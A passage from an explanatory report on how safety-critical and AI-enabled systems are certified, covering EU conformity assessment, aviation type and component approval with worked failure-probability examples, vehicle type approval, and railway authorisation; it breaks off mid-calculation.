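# Certifying complex AI-enabled systems: type approval, component certification and whole-system authorisation

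## What is certified, by whom and on what evidence

Certification is the formal approval that a safety-critical system, one whose failure could injure or kill people, needs before anyone may use it. Aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices all need some form of it. The arrangements differ considerably between industries, but three questions are enough to describe any of them: what the approval covers, who gives it, and whether it depends on meeting written requirements or on showing that the risks are acceptable. The same questions apply to an AI-enabled system, meaning one with at least one learned component. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. For example, a car's pedestrian detector learns from labelled photographs of streets.

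Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. For example, a baker who sells 800-gram loaves might weigh a few from each batch. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, divides the work into steps. The assessor selects what to examine (some loaves from the batch), determines its characteristics by testing or inspection, and reviews whether the results are adequate. Someone then decides whether the evidence shows that the object meets the requirements and, if it does, issues a statement confirming this. To keep the statement valid, the assessor repeats parts of the work at intervals, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw the statement. The statement provides assurance but is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

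### What the approval covers

A part is the smallest thing an assessor can approve. In component certification, the assessor approves a part against its own specification, separately from any system that contains it. A car tyre, for example, carries its approval mark whichever car it is fitted to. EU law also treats some parts as products in their own right. According to the law firm Cooley (2022), a spare part that counts as a finished product under the rules must comply with them when it goes on sale.

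Type approval is an authority's approval of a design, and it covers every unit built to that design. To approve a new car model, for example, the authority examines samples and documents but does not examine each car built afterwards. This saves a great deal of work, but it relies on the later cars being the same as the samples.

Some systems need whole-system authorisation, which is permission to put a complete, integrated system into use in a defined setting. A ski lift with approved cables, motors and cabins may still need permission to carry passengers up a particular slope. For automated vehicles, the setting is called the operational design domain, meaning the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is designed to work. A driverless shuttle's domain might be one road between a station and a car park, in daylight, below 25 km/h.

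An approval can also cover an organisation. The assessor then often examines the organisation's safety management system, which is its standing procedures for finding, controlling and monitoring safety risks. At a public swimming pool, a simple system consists of scheduled water tests, lifeguard drills and a log of near-accidents.

### Who judges

In first-party assessment, the maker assesses its own product, as when a baker weighs the loaves. Assessment by a consultant whom the maker hires and controls also counts as first-party. ISO/IEC define the second party as anyone with a user's interest in the product. Examples are a supermarket that weighs the loaves it buys and a regulator that acts to protect consumers and the public. Third-party assessment comes from a body independent of both maker and user, such as an outside laboratory.

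ISO/IEC reserve "certification" for statements by third parties, call the maker's own statement a "declaration", and have no term for a second party's statement. Lawmakers use "certification" more loosely. For example, an aviation authority that approves an aircraft design issues a "type certificate", although a regulator is not a third party in ISO/IEC's scheme.

Where EU product law requires an outside assessor, it is usually a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under a given law. A firm that makes climbing harnesses, for example, sends its design to one before selling them. ERA's *Notification*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, explains that the body is "notified" because the national authority informs the Commission and the other member states that it has designated the body and that the body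 meets the legal requirements. According to the European Commission, manufacturers may choose any body designated for the procedure they need, and they pay for the service, which gives the body a commercial reason to be lenient. The rules try to offset this with duties of independence and impartiality and regular checks on competence.

The involvement of a notified body can mean very different amounts of scrutiny. EU law has a common menu of procedures, called modules. The current version belongs to a package of 2008 that EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes as a source of standard provisions for each sector's law. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two European standards organisations, sets the menu out:

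- In module A the maker checks its own design and production, with no outside body.
- In module B a notified body examines a design or a specimen and certifies the type. Another module must follow, to cover production.
- In module G the notified body verifies every single product.
- In module H it assesses the maker's quality system for design and production, and there is no approved type. Module H1 adds an examination of the design.

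Two products can both have passed a notified body even though the body examined every unit of one and mostly examined procedures for the other.

Whichever module applies, the legal duty stays with the manufacturer. The European Union's *Conformity assessment*, official guidance for businesses, makes the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that the assessment happens, even when it subcontracts design or production. The EU AI Act, under which some high-risk systems are self-assessed and others go to a notified body, puts the corresponding duty on the provider. The provider is the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. If a recruitment company commissions a CV-sorting tool from a contractor and sells it under its own brand, the provider is the recruitment company rather than the contractor.

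### Specification or risk

Some requirements are so exact that checking them is nearly mechanical. EU product laws mostly state general aims and leave the exact requirements to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once a harmonised standard is cited in the Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. For example, the law requires that a toy for small children not choke them, and under the standard a loose part fails if it fits wholly inside a small cylinder that the standard describes.

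The European Commission stresses that following such a standard is voluntary. A maker may choose another technical solution but must then explain in more detail how the product meets the law. The presumption also does not protect the maker completely. *Presumption of conformity*, guidance from KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, warns that citation in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect.

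Standards also arrive late. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation with clearer deadlines and wider use of interim documents. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission expects the changes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal. Even if standards take four years, makers of new kinds of product will often have none to follow.

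Approval can instead rest on demonstrated risk management, in which the applicant shows that it has found the hazards and reduced their risks to an acceptable level. For example, a company that wants to hold a fireworks display on a town beach has no rulebook for that particular beach. It therefore lists what could go wrong, sets a distance for the crowd and a wind speed at which it will cancel, and explains to the council why the remaining risk is tolerable. If it writes this up as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the display is acceptably safe for that use in that environment, it has produced a safety case.

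Some of the evidence for learned components comes from learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence in a component by controlling its data, training and verification. Developers plan which data to train the component on, record the training, and test the component on data that was not used in training.

The two bases overlap. Under ISO/IEC standards, a "specified requirement" can be general or detailed, and an inspector may use professional judgement to assess conformity with a general one. "The machine must not endanger its operator" is a general requirement, and showing that a machine meets it requires an argument about risk. EU law explicitly combines the two bases by requiring manufacturers to analyse risks whether or not they follow a standard. In practice, the bases differ in how much judgement the assessor must use. Two competent inspectors with the same test cylinder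 should reach the same answer about a toy, while two competent reviewers may disagree about a fireworks plan.

### Judge and basis are separate choices

People tend to assume that a specification goes with an outside inspector and a risk argument with a company's own word. In fact every combination of judge and basis exists:

| Who judges | Conformity to a specification | Showing that the risk is acceptable |
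|---|---|---|
| The maker | Radio equipment built to harmonised standards (EU) | Most ordinary machinery (EU) |
| An independent body | Protective equipment against medium and high risks (EU) | Significant changes to a railway (EU) |
| A public authority | Type approval of cars (EU) | Offshore oil and gas installations (Britain) |

CEN-CENELEC explain that a maker of radio equipment can declare conformity itself under module A if it follows harmonised standards, but generally needs a notified body if it departs from them. Protective equipment against minor risks also goes through module A, while higher categories need a notified body to examine the type. For cars, the national approval authority grants type approval.

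In every row of the right-hand column, the applicant makes the argument about risk, and the rows differ only in who judges it. A manufacturer of ordinary machinery assesses the hazards, reduces them, documents the result and signs its own declaration. The EU's common safety method for railways requires an independent assessment body to check how the company proposing a significant change has managed its risks. For an offshore platform in British waters, the regulator must accept the operator's safety case before operations may start. The machinery entry is the least clear-cut of the six, because machinery law also contains detailed requirements and many manufacturers rely on standards to meet them.

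Whether a product has been independently assessed is therefore a separate question from whether it is safe. An outside body can carefully check that a product meets a poor specification, and a maker can produce an honest and thorough risk analysis that nobody else reads.

### Who checks the checkers

An independent assessor is of little use if it is incompetent or too close to its clients, and accreditation is the usual safeguard. ISO/IEC define accreditation as a third party's formal statement that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific assessment activities. Similarly, an inspector might check that a garage is fit to carry out roadworthiness tests without testing any customer's car.

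The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body. Unlike notified bodies, which compete for customers, accreditation bodies work as public authorities and do not compete with one another, according to LASA's *The European System of Accreditation*, a Lithuanian government summary. A state gives a notified body its legal role through a separate act called designation. The regulation makes accreditation the preferred proof of competence, but a national authority may evaluate a body itself if it has the means. For medical devices, national authorities vet each candidate body together with experts from other European countries, according to the European Commission.

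Accreditation bodies must themselves meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011. They rely on mutual recognition among peers, with no inspector above them. In Europe, the European cooperation for Accreditation runs the agreement under which they accept each other's work. Worldwide, two older organisations did this job, one for laboratories and one for certification, until Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over from both on 1 January 2026. A large part of the purpose is to help trade, since an exporter need not pay for the same test twice if one country accepts results from another's accredited laboratories.

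An accreditation body examines how an assessor works but does not redo its assessments, so an accredited assessor can still issue a wrong certificate. The European Union also warns businesses about bodies that issue "voluntary certificates" for products outside the area for which a state has notified them. For example, a body notified only for machinery has no authority to certify protective equipment, and the law does not accept its certificate for that equipment as proof of compliance.

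### What a management-system certificate covers

Companies that sell AI often advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, the procedures by which an organisation develops or uses AI. An assessment body audits those procedures before awarding the certificate. Kuch and Kirmes, of Germany's national accreditation body, explain in *AI Certification* that the certificate is evidence that the organisation can set up and run such a system. The audit does not establish that any one model is accurate or robust, and two products from the same certified company may differ widely. Product certification falls under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and requires the assessor to examine a particular AI system or its parts, such as the dataset, the model or the software.

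Kuch and Kirmes nevertheless call management certificates "the only trust anchor available" for complex models such as deep neural networks. They argue that there are no agreed measures or thresholds for properties like the bias of a dataset or the robustness of a model, so assessors have to work indirectly, through the management system and monitoring in use.

Medical software offers some support for this. CEN-CENELEC report that under the EU's older device rules, notified bodies insisted on assessing the full quality system of any maker of software devices, because software cannot be tested exhaustively. The current rules no longer require this, but CEN-CENELEC know of no such manufacturer that has chosen type examination and production checks instead. The parallel is only partial, because a notified body assessing a quality system under module H checks whether it will make the products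 meet their legal requirements, while an ISO/IEC 42001 audit has no such fixed product requirements to check against. If nobody has agreed how robust a model must be, a company can follow its monitoring procedure and still not know when to withdraw the model.

All these arrangements are harder to apply to AI-enabled systems, for three reasons. A learned component gets its behaviour from data, so nobody can specify in advance everything it should do and check each item. Many systems combine datasets, models and software from several suppliers, and the company applying for approval may not hold the evidence an assessor needs. Makers also update these systems often, and Cooley notes that EU product rules can require a new assessment whenever a product has been "substantially modified".

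## How types and components are approved

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, regulators must separately approve its design, the factory that builds it, and each individual aircraft. Many of its parts also have their own approvals. In the United States the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the EU it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Their procedures are similar. According to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, the two authorities validate each other's certificates under an EU-US agreement.

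### From application to type certificate

A company that has designed a large aeroplane applies for a type certificate for the design. Before EASA sets up a team of specialists, its staff check that the company is capable of the work. EASA's *From idea to the sky* explains that a design organisation needs its own approval, for which it must show suitable procedures, skills and resources. The company then presents the aeroplane to the specialists and points out anything new or unusual.

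The two sides next settle the certification basis, which is the list of requirements that the design must meet. It starts from the rules in force on the date of application, so the company does not have to redesign the aeroplane each time a rule changes. For a large aeroplane, those rules stay fixed for five years. If the company takes longer, eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the online text of the US rules, allows it either to apply again under the current rules or to extend the old application and meet the rules in force on a date no more than five years before the certificate is issued. A company that applied in 2026 and received its certificate in 2033 would have to meet at least the rules of 2028.

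When a design has a feature that the rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements meant to make that product as safe as the ordinary rules would. The FAA did this for the Boeing 787's large lithium-ion batteries. If a design cannot meet the intent of a specification, EASA may accept mitigating factors as long as the design still achieves the safety objective, according to EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*.

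The company then proposes a certification programme, which states how it will show compliance with each requirement. It might fire dead birds at the windscreen to meet a requirement on bird strikes, or calculate a wing's strength and then test a real wing to meet one on wing strength. EASA has to accept these methods, and at the same stage it decides which parts of the work to check itself, based on their risk.

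The demonstration takes longest. Engineers use analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests. Under the US rules, whatever the company presents for an official test must match the drawings, and nobody may alter it between the company's own check and the test. The company's pilots fly the aeroplane first, and the FAA must have their signed report before official flight tests begin.

The company shows that its design complies with the requirements, and the authority makes a separate legal finding that it does. EASA's *Certification Process for TC, RTC, STC, Changes, Repairs, ETSO Authorizations* (2025), an instruction for its staff, describes the authority's checking as "sampled". Specialists read some of the documents, watch some of the tests and carry out some audits and flights. In the United States, the FAA must conclude that the design meets every applicable requirement, or makes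 up for any shortfall with something equally safe, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. Because of the second condition, a company cannot rely on a gap in the rules, and approval can still involve a judgement about risk despite the very detailed specifications.

Problems often remain near the end of certification, and EASA's instruction suggests sorting them into categories. A failure to meet the certification basis blocks the certificate until the company fixes it or finds an accepted alternative, such as an operating limit that restores full compliance. If the aeroplane complies but does not yet work quite as its designers intended, the company can receive the certificate and finish the work by an agreed deadline. EASA warns its staff that the last six months bring a heavy workload and unexpected problems. It tells them to keep the applicant's deadlines in mind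 but stay focused on safety, which suggests that commercial pressure reaches the authority's own engineers.

The type certificate covers the drawings, materials, manufacturing processes and operating limits, and records the rules the design meets. It does not expire. Because it approves one specific design, later changes need approval too, and another company that wants to make a major modification usually needs a supplemental type certificate.

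### From the design to each aircraft

The holder of a type certificate applies for a production certificate, which approves the quality system meant to ensure that the factory follows the design. According to the eCFR, the quality system must control drawings, suppliers, inspections and defective parts, and it normally includes a test flight of every aircraft built. The FAA can inspect the factory and its suppliers at any time.

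Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in safe operating condition. If the factory has a production certificate, the applicant does not have to prove anything further, although the FAA may inspect the aircraft. If the factory does not have one, the FAA must inspect each aircraft before issuing the airworthiness certificate. The airworthiness certificate stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

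### How severity sets the allowed probability

Most requirements for a large aeroplane concern specific items, such as doors or brakes, but one general rule applies to nearly all its systems and limits how often they may fail. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the official guidance on this rule, asks engineers to identify each "failure condition", meaning a failure or combination of failures together with its effect on the aeroplane and the people in it. Failure conditions with worse effects must be rarer.

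| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

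The last column comes from DO-178, a document on aircraft software that the American standards body RTCA publishes and the FAA accepts as guidance. DO-178 also has a level E for software whose failure would not affect safety.

To reach the figure of one in a billion, the International Federation of Airworthiness starts with a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aeroplane's systems together. It assumes that a large aeroplane has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target equally among them gives one in a billion per flight hour for each. The 100 is a round number rather than a count, and a modern aeroplane may have more or fewer such conditions.

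The aim is that no catastrophic failure condition should occur during the life of an aircraft type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have roughly a 9% chance of occurring in that time. With 100 such conditions, the fleet could expect about nine catastrophic accidents. The system works well only if most conditions are much rarer than the rule requires.

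Flight tests can't confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. The US rules require at least 300 hours of flight tests for reliability when an aeroplane has a new type of turbine engine, and at least 150 hours otherwise. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts. The FAA treats the result as an aid to judgement and says that meeting the number is some evidence, but not necessarily enough.

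The Boeing 787's batteries show why this caution is sensible. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries failed in January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, and the FAA grounded the aircraft. Boeing's arithmetic may have been correct, because a calculation can include only the kinds of failure that the engineers have thought of.

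### A worked example

Suppose a new aeroplane has electronic controls for its elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. Losing these controls would be catastrophic, so the probability of losing them must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

A single computer is not acceptable, however reliable it is, because the rule also says that no single failure may be catastrophic. The designers therefore install two computers, each able to move the elevators alone, and allow each to fail once in 100,000 hours. On a five-hour flight, each has a 5 in 100,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same flight is:

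(5 × 10⁻⁵) × (5 × 10⁻⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

The FAA's method divides this by the length of the flight:

2.5 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 5 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

This is half the limit, so the design passes. The computer supplier now has its own target of one failure in 100,000 hours, which it can realistically check with tests and service records. Dividing the limit this way gives suppliers targets they can test, even though nobody could test the original limit.

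The result depends on both computers working at take-off. Suppose instead that the second computer is a backup, and that nobody would notice it had failed until mechanics tested it, which they do every 100 flight hours. On average, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the backup has already failed when the first computer fails. The combined probability rises to about 5 in a billion per hour. The FAA allows a calculated figure up to about three times the limit, so this design does not meet the requirement. The designers could add a monitor that warns the crew as soon as the backup stops working.

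The two failures must also be independent. If both computers draw power from the same cable, a break in the cable stops both, and the FAA treats this as a single failure. Engineers therefore look for anything the computers share, including power, cooling and location.

Software is harder to deal with. If both computers run the same program, one programming error can stop them at the same moment, so engineers can't work out the chance of both failing by multiplying their failure rates. Unlike a wire, which breaks at random, a programming error is there from the start and causes trouble whenever the right conditions arise. Engineers can find errors in a simple system by testing every possible state, but a complex system has too many states for this.

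Aviation authorities accept development assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. The amount of work depends on how severe a failure would be. The current edition of DO-178 sets 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for level B, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program lowers the nose when the speed is low and the flaps are up, testers must show that changing either the speed or the flaps alone can change whether the program lowers the nose.

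In the example, the shared program must meet level A. The designers could instead have two teams develop different programs independently. ARP 4754, an industry guideline that the FAA recognises, would then allow level B for both, or level A for one and level C for the other.

An assurance level describes how carefully people developed the software, and nobody can convert it into a failure rate. The whole calculation therefore combines a failure rate for the hardware with a judgement about how well the software was developed. This approach has worked well in aviation for conventional programs, which engineers can trace line by line to written requirements. The equivalent work for a learned component is much less clear.

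Many safety analyses also rely on pilots to respond correctly to warnings. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. The analysis may instead assume that pilots respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the necessary response does not overload them. The applicant must first check that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. Mistaken assumptions about pilots' reactions played a part in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

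### Why an approved component still needs approval to be installed

Aircraft makers buy much of their equipment from specialists, who often sell the same model to several makers. A Technical Standard Order (TSO) is a minimum performance standard that the FAA sets for one kind of article, such as an altimeter or a seat belt. The supplier certifies that its article meets the standard and sends the FAA the technical data. If the FAA is satisfied with the data and the supplier's quality system, it issues an authorisation that lets the supplier put the TSO mark on the article. EASA runs a similar scheme with European Technical Standard Orders.

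A TSO authorisation approves the design and production of an article. FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* explains that the authorisation does not allow anyone to install the article in an aircraft, because the standard is independent of where the article will go. The installer needs a separate approval, and to get it must show that the aircraft still meets its own requirements with the article in place. FAA's *Technical Standard Order Program* (2017) adds that the scheme is voluntary, since a manufacturer can instead have an article approved as part of the whole aircraft.

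Equipment needs a second approval when it is installed, because the supplier cannot determine in its laboratory how serious a failure would be. That depends on the rest of the aircraft. For example, the failure of a display that shows the aeroplane's height is a minor problem if the display is a spare, but much more serious if it is one of only two that the pilots have in cloud. The installer also has to check that conditions on board are no harsher than those in the supplier's tests, since the equipment may end up in a compartment that is hotter than the test temperature.

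The approval may also cover less than the buyer expects. According to the FAA's *Installation of TSOA Articles and LODA Appliances* (2011), the agency can authorise an incomplete article that meets only part of the standard, or one that departs from it in equally safe ways. An article can also have functions that the standard does not mention. If a display can also show weather maps, for example, somebody has to assess most of the evidence for the maps when the display is installed in the aircraft.

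Updates add a further difficulty because a supplier may make minor changes to an authorised article without asking the FAA first, and the only sign may be a new software version number. A change that is minor for the article could still affect whether the aircraft meets its requirements. The FAA therefore makes the company that holds the aircraft's approval responsible for evaluating such changes, and advises it to keep a list of the versions it has checked. The company can do this only if it learns of the change and understands it well enough to judge its effects.

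The component approval still saves a good deal of work. Where the supplier's approved data already satisfy one of the aircraft's requirements, the installer can use them and the FAA does not evaluate them again. For many replacement parts, the FAA also issues a parts manufacturer approval, which requires checking the part against the requirements of the particular product it will go into. The buyer then knows more about whether the part suits that product, but the approval covers fewer aircraft.

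### How the EU approves road vehicles

The EU uses the same basic ideas for cars, but approvals of parts feed more directly into the approval of the whole vehicle. The framework law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, distinguishes three kinds of part:

- A system is a group of devices that together perform a function in the vehicle, such as braking.
- A component is a device that can have its own approval independently of any vehicle, such as a headlamp.
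- A separate technical unit is a device that can have its own approval only in relation to specified types of vehicle. A protective bar for the front of certain off-road models is an example.

A manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state. A technical service, a testing organisation the authority has designated, carries out or supervises the tests. In the step-by-step procedure, the manufacturer collects certificates for the systems, components and separate technical units and presents them all to the authority. The authority checks sample vehicles against the documents before it approves the complete type. Manufacturers can also have everything approved in a single step, or combine the two methods.

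One set of rules covers a car's headlamp itself, including the brightness and shape of its beam, and another covers its installation, including its height and position on the car. As with the TSO, an approved part therefore has to be checked again once it is installed. This check is usually simpler for a car, because the installation rules give exact measurements and the lamp interacts with little else. It is harder for electronic systems that share sensors and software.

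The manufacturer must also show that it can keep building vehicles that match the approved type, a requirement known as conformity of production. The authority examines the manufacturer's arrangements before granting approval and can test samples from the factory afterwards. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity with each car. In aviation, the authority or someone acting for it issues the corresponding document.

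Other member states must accept the approval, so a car that the Dutch authority has approved can go on sale in Spain without a second examination. A state can restrict vehicles that pose a serious risk even if they comply with the rules, but it must follow an EU procedure. Recognition also means that a mistake by one authority affects the whole EU, and a manufacturer can choose which authority to approach.

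The Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 exposed a weakness in the older rules. Volkswagen's software recognised the official test and reduced emissions during it, so the cars passed although they polluted far more on the road. Checking the production line could not catch this, because the cars matched the approved type. The 2018 regulation requires member states to check vehicles already on the market, and allows the European Commission to run its own tests and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. These checks help to catch products that behave differently under test.

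### Findings by the manufacturer's own staff

Both industries let manufacturers do some of the authority's work. EU law allows a car maker's own test department to act as a technical service for a limited list of requirements. Aviation allows much more. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a company's employees can make findings and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf. When Boeing first received this authority, AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification* reported that the company's role included overseeing tests and certifying new designs. The FAA set up a special office to review Boeing's internal reports and audit its inspections.

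Unlike in ordinary self-assessment, the members of Boeing's ODA unit who accept the evidence that a wing is strong enough act for the FAA, although Boeing pays their salaries. The engineers who produce that evidence act for Boeing. The FAA describes the unit as an independent group within the company.

EASA also reduces its own workload, but it does so by approving the design organisation, relying on that organisation's engineers to verify compliance, and checking a sample of their work according to risk. In both systems, most of the detailed checking takes place inside the company.

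The main argument for delegation is that inspectors' time is limited. The FAA returned part of Boeing's authority in September 2025, saying that this would allow more inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends. An inspector who examines finished aircraft may find a fault only after other parts have covered it. The company's engineers also know the product better than any outsider can. The objection is that they have colleagues, managers and delivery dates to consider, and even an honest employee can find it hard to delay an aircraft that the company needs to sell.

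Controls on delegation are meant to address this. Authorisations last for a limited time, and the FAA renewed Boeing's for three years from June 2025. A 2020 US law, passed after the 737 MAX crashes, gives the FAA more say over who serves in these units and penalises managers who interfere with them. It also restricts delegation for critical new design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA can also take back delegated work. It stopped Boeing issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems.

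Boeing has since regained these powers. From September 2025 it could issue certificates in alternating weeks, according to Airways, and the FAA restored the authority for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that an eight-month review found that production quality was consistent and that Boeing's checks and the FAA's gave comparable results. Alternating weeks let the FAA compare its own inspectors directly with Boeing's on the same production lines, which it can rarely do. However, Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was watching and may have been more careful than usual. The comparison also covered only whether finished aircraft matched their approved design, which is much easier to judge than whether a new design is safe.

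## How a whole system is authorised for use

A driver can take an approved car onto almost any public road without checking that the two are compatible, but a railway operator must check that an approved train suits the line, because a train depends much more on the track, power supply and signals around it. A train that is slightly too wide may hit a platform, and one with the wrong signalling equipment may not receive an order to stop. Railway approvals therefore need to take account of where a train will run and who will run it.

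In the EU, these approvals build on one another. *Directive (EU) 2016/797 of the European Parliament and of the Council* covers parts, trains and track on the main rail network, but not metros or trams. A companion directive, 2016/798, covers the operator. Most technical requirements come from technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), which are detailed EU rules for each main part of the railway.

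| What needs approval | Who signs | What the signature means |
|---|---|---|
| A part | The manufacturer, with a notified body's certificate where the TSI requires one | The part meets its specification |
| A subsystem, such as the on-board signalling | The applicant, after a notified body has verified it | The subsystem meets EU and national rules |
| A vehicle | The EU's railway agency (ERA) or a national safety authority | The vehicle may go on the market for a stated area of use |
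| Track, power supply and trackside signals | The national safety authority | The installation may enter service |
| A vehicle on a particular route | The operator alone | The vehicle suits the route and the rest of the train |
| The operator | ERA or a national safety authority | The company can manage the safety of its services |

### From a part to a train in service

Suppose an operator buys a new type of electric train to run between two EU countries. The pantograph is the arm on its roof that collects current from the overhead wire. The directive calls such a part an interoperability constituent, because trains can't run freely across the network unless it works properly. Software can be a constituent too. Depending on the TSI, a notified body may certify that the pantograph meets its specification in isolation, and also that it is suitable for use in its railway environment. The certificate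 of suitability covers more than an aviation TSO authorisation, which applies only to the article itself.

The train's two subsystems are the rolling stock and the on-board control and signalling equipment. A notified body checks each one from design to final acceptance, including its interfaces with the surrounding system. If national rules also apply, a body designated by the member state checks compliance with them. The applicant, often the manufacturer, then declares on its "sole responsibility" that the subsystem meets the rules.

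To put the whole train on the market, the applicant must name its area of use, meaning the networks where it will run. The file must show that the subsystems have their declarations, are technically compatible and are safe in combination, and that the train suits those networks. Because this train will cross a border, ERA decides whether to authorise it, after consulting both national authorities. For a train that stays in one country, the applicant can choose the national authority instead.

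The authorities check that the file is complete, relevant and consistent, which takes much less work than repeating the tests. They can ask for tests on the network if they have justified doubts. If a national authority objects to part of the file and an appeal board upholds the objection, ERA excludes the disputed parts of the network from the area of use.

ERA authorises the type together with the first train. Each later train needs only a declaration that it conforms to the type, and receives its own authorisation without further checks. Vehicle authorisation is therefore close to an ordinary type approval with a geographical limit.

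Track, power supply and trackside signals need separate authorisation from the authority of the country where they stand. For ERTMS, the common European signalling system, ERA must also approve the planned trackside design before the buyer invites bids. This approval should prevent countries from buying versions that don't work together.

Before using the train, the operator must check that it has been authorised and registered, is compatible with the route, and fits properly into the train formation. EIM's *Route Compatibility Checks* (2019), a note from an association of infrastructure managers, explains that EU reforms made operators responsible for this check, and no authority countersigns it.

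The operator relies mainly on a register of infrastructure. If the register gives the wrong clearance for a tunnel, a careful check can still give the wrong answer. Transportstyrelsen's *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026), the Swedish transport agency's account of an EU rail committee meeting in June 2026, reports that two member states raised questions about the register's quality. ERA told the same meeting that it had given a digital tool for route checks lower priority than work on the registers.

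The operator also needs a safety certificate, which it gets by showing that its safety management system covers matters such as staff training, maintenance and emergencies. The certificate lasts up to five years. CER's *Revision of the ERA Regulation* (2026), a position paper from a railway association, notes that ERA issues these certificates as well as vehicle authorisations. ERA can therefore assess both the train and the company that runs it, but in separate procedures.

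### The common safety method

Notified bodies mostly check subsystems against written requirements, but subsystems that each meet their requirements can still be dangerous in combination. Applicants use the common safety method, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), to help show that the combination is safe. The method applies to technical, operational and organisational changes anywhere on the railway.

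The proposer is whoever wants to make the change. If the change affects safety, the proposer first judges whether it is significant. That judgement depends on how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, how easily people could monitor or reverse it, and whether it adds to other recent changes. A proposer that decides a change is not significant only has to document its reasons.

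For a significant change, the proposer first defines the system: its purpose, functions, boundaries, interfaces and environment, the safety measures already in place, and any assumptions that limit the analysis. A competent team then looks for all reasonably foreseeable hazards and enters them in a hazard record. The team can set aside hazards whose risk is so small that further measures would be unreasonable, but it must still record them and explain why it set them aside.

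The proposer can choose any of three ways to show that each remaining risk is acceptable, and the independent assessor is not allowed to impose one. For example, one hazard is that a door on the new train unlocks while the train is moving fast.

#### Following a code of practice

A code of practice is a written set of rules that controls a hazard if applied correctly. The code must be widely recognised in the railway industry, or the assessor must accept the proposer's reasons for using it. A TSI can serve as a code if it is relevant to the hazard.

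Suppose a recognised code requires a device that keeps every door locked above walking pace. If the new doors comply, the proposer can treat the risk as acceptable without calculating it, and the code becomes a safety requirement for the train. The proposer must still check for departures from the code. If the new train unlocks its doors just before it stops, to save time at stations, the proposer must show that this is at least as safe as following the code.

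#### Comparing with a reference system

Suppose instead that the operator has used similar doors on an older train for ten years. The proposer can use the older train as a reference system if its doors have proved acceptably safe and would still qualify for approval today. The two sets of doors must also have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar operating and environmental conditions.

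A door design's good record on a quiet rural line may be poor evidence that it is safe on a commuter train where passengers lean against the doors. If the new doors have a different electronic controller, the proposer must show that the difference does not make them less safe.

#### Estimating the risk explicitly

If neither a code nor a reference system covers the hazard, the proposer must estimate the risk, in words, numbers or both. For failures of electrical and electronic systems, including programmable ones, the regulation gives two design targets:

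- If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several, it may happen at most once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).
- If a failure could lead directly to a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, it may happen at most once in 10 million operating hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

A door that unlocks at speed would most likely kill one person, so the target is 10⁻⁷. Suppose the controller of each door wrongly sends an unlock command once in 10,000 hours, and a separate electronic speed check fails to block one in 10,000 of these commands. If the two failures are independent, the rate for one door is:

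10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per operating hour

This is ten times better than the target. But if the train has 16 such doors, the rate for the whole train is:

16 × 10⁻⁸ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per operating hour

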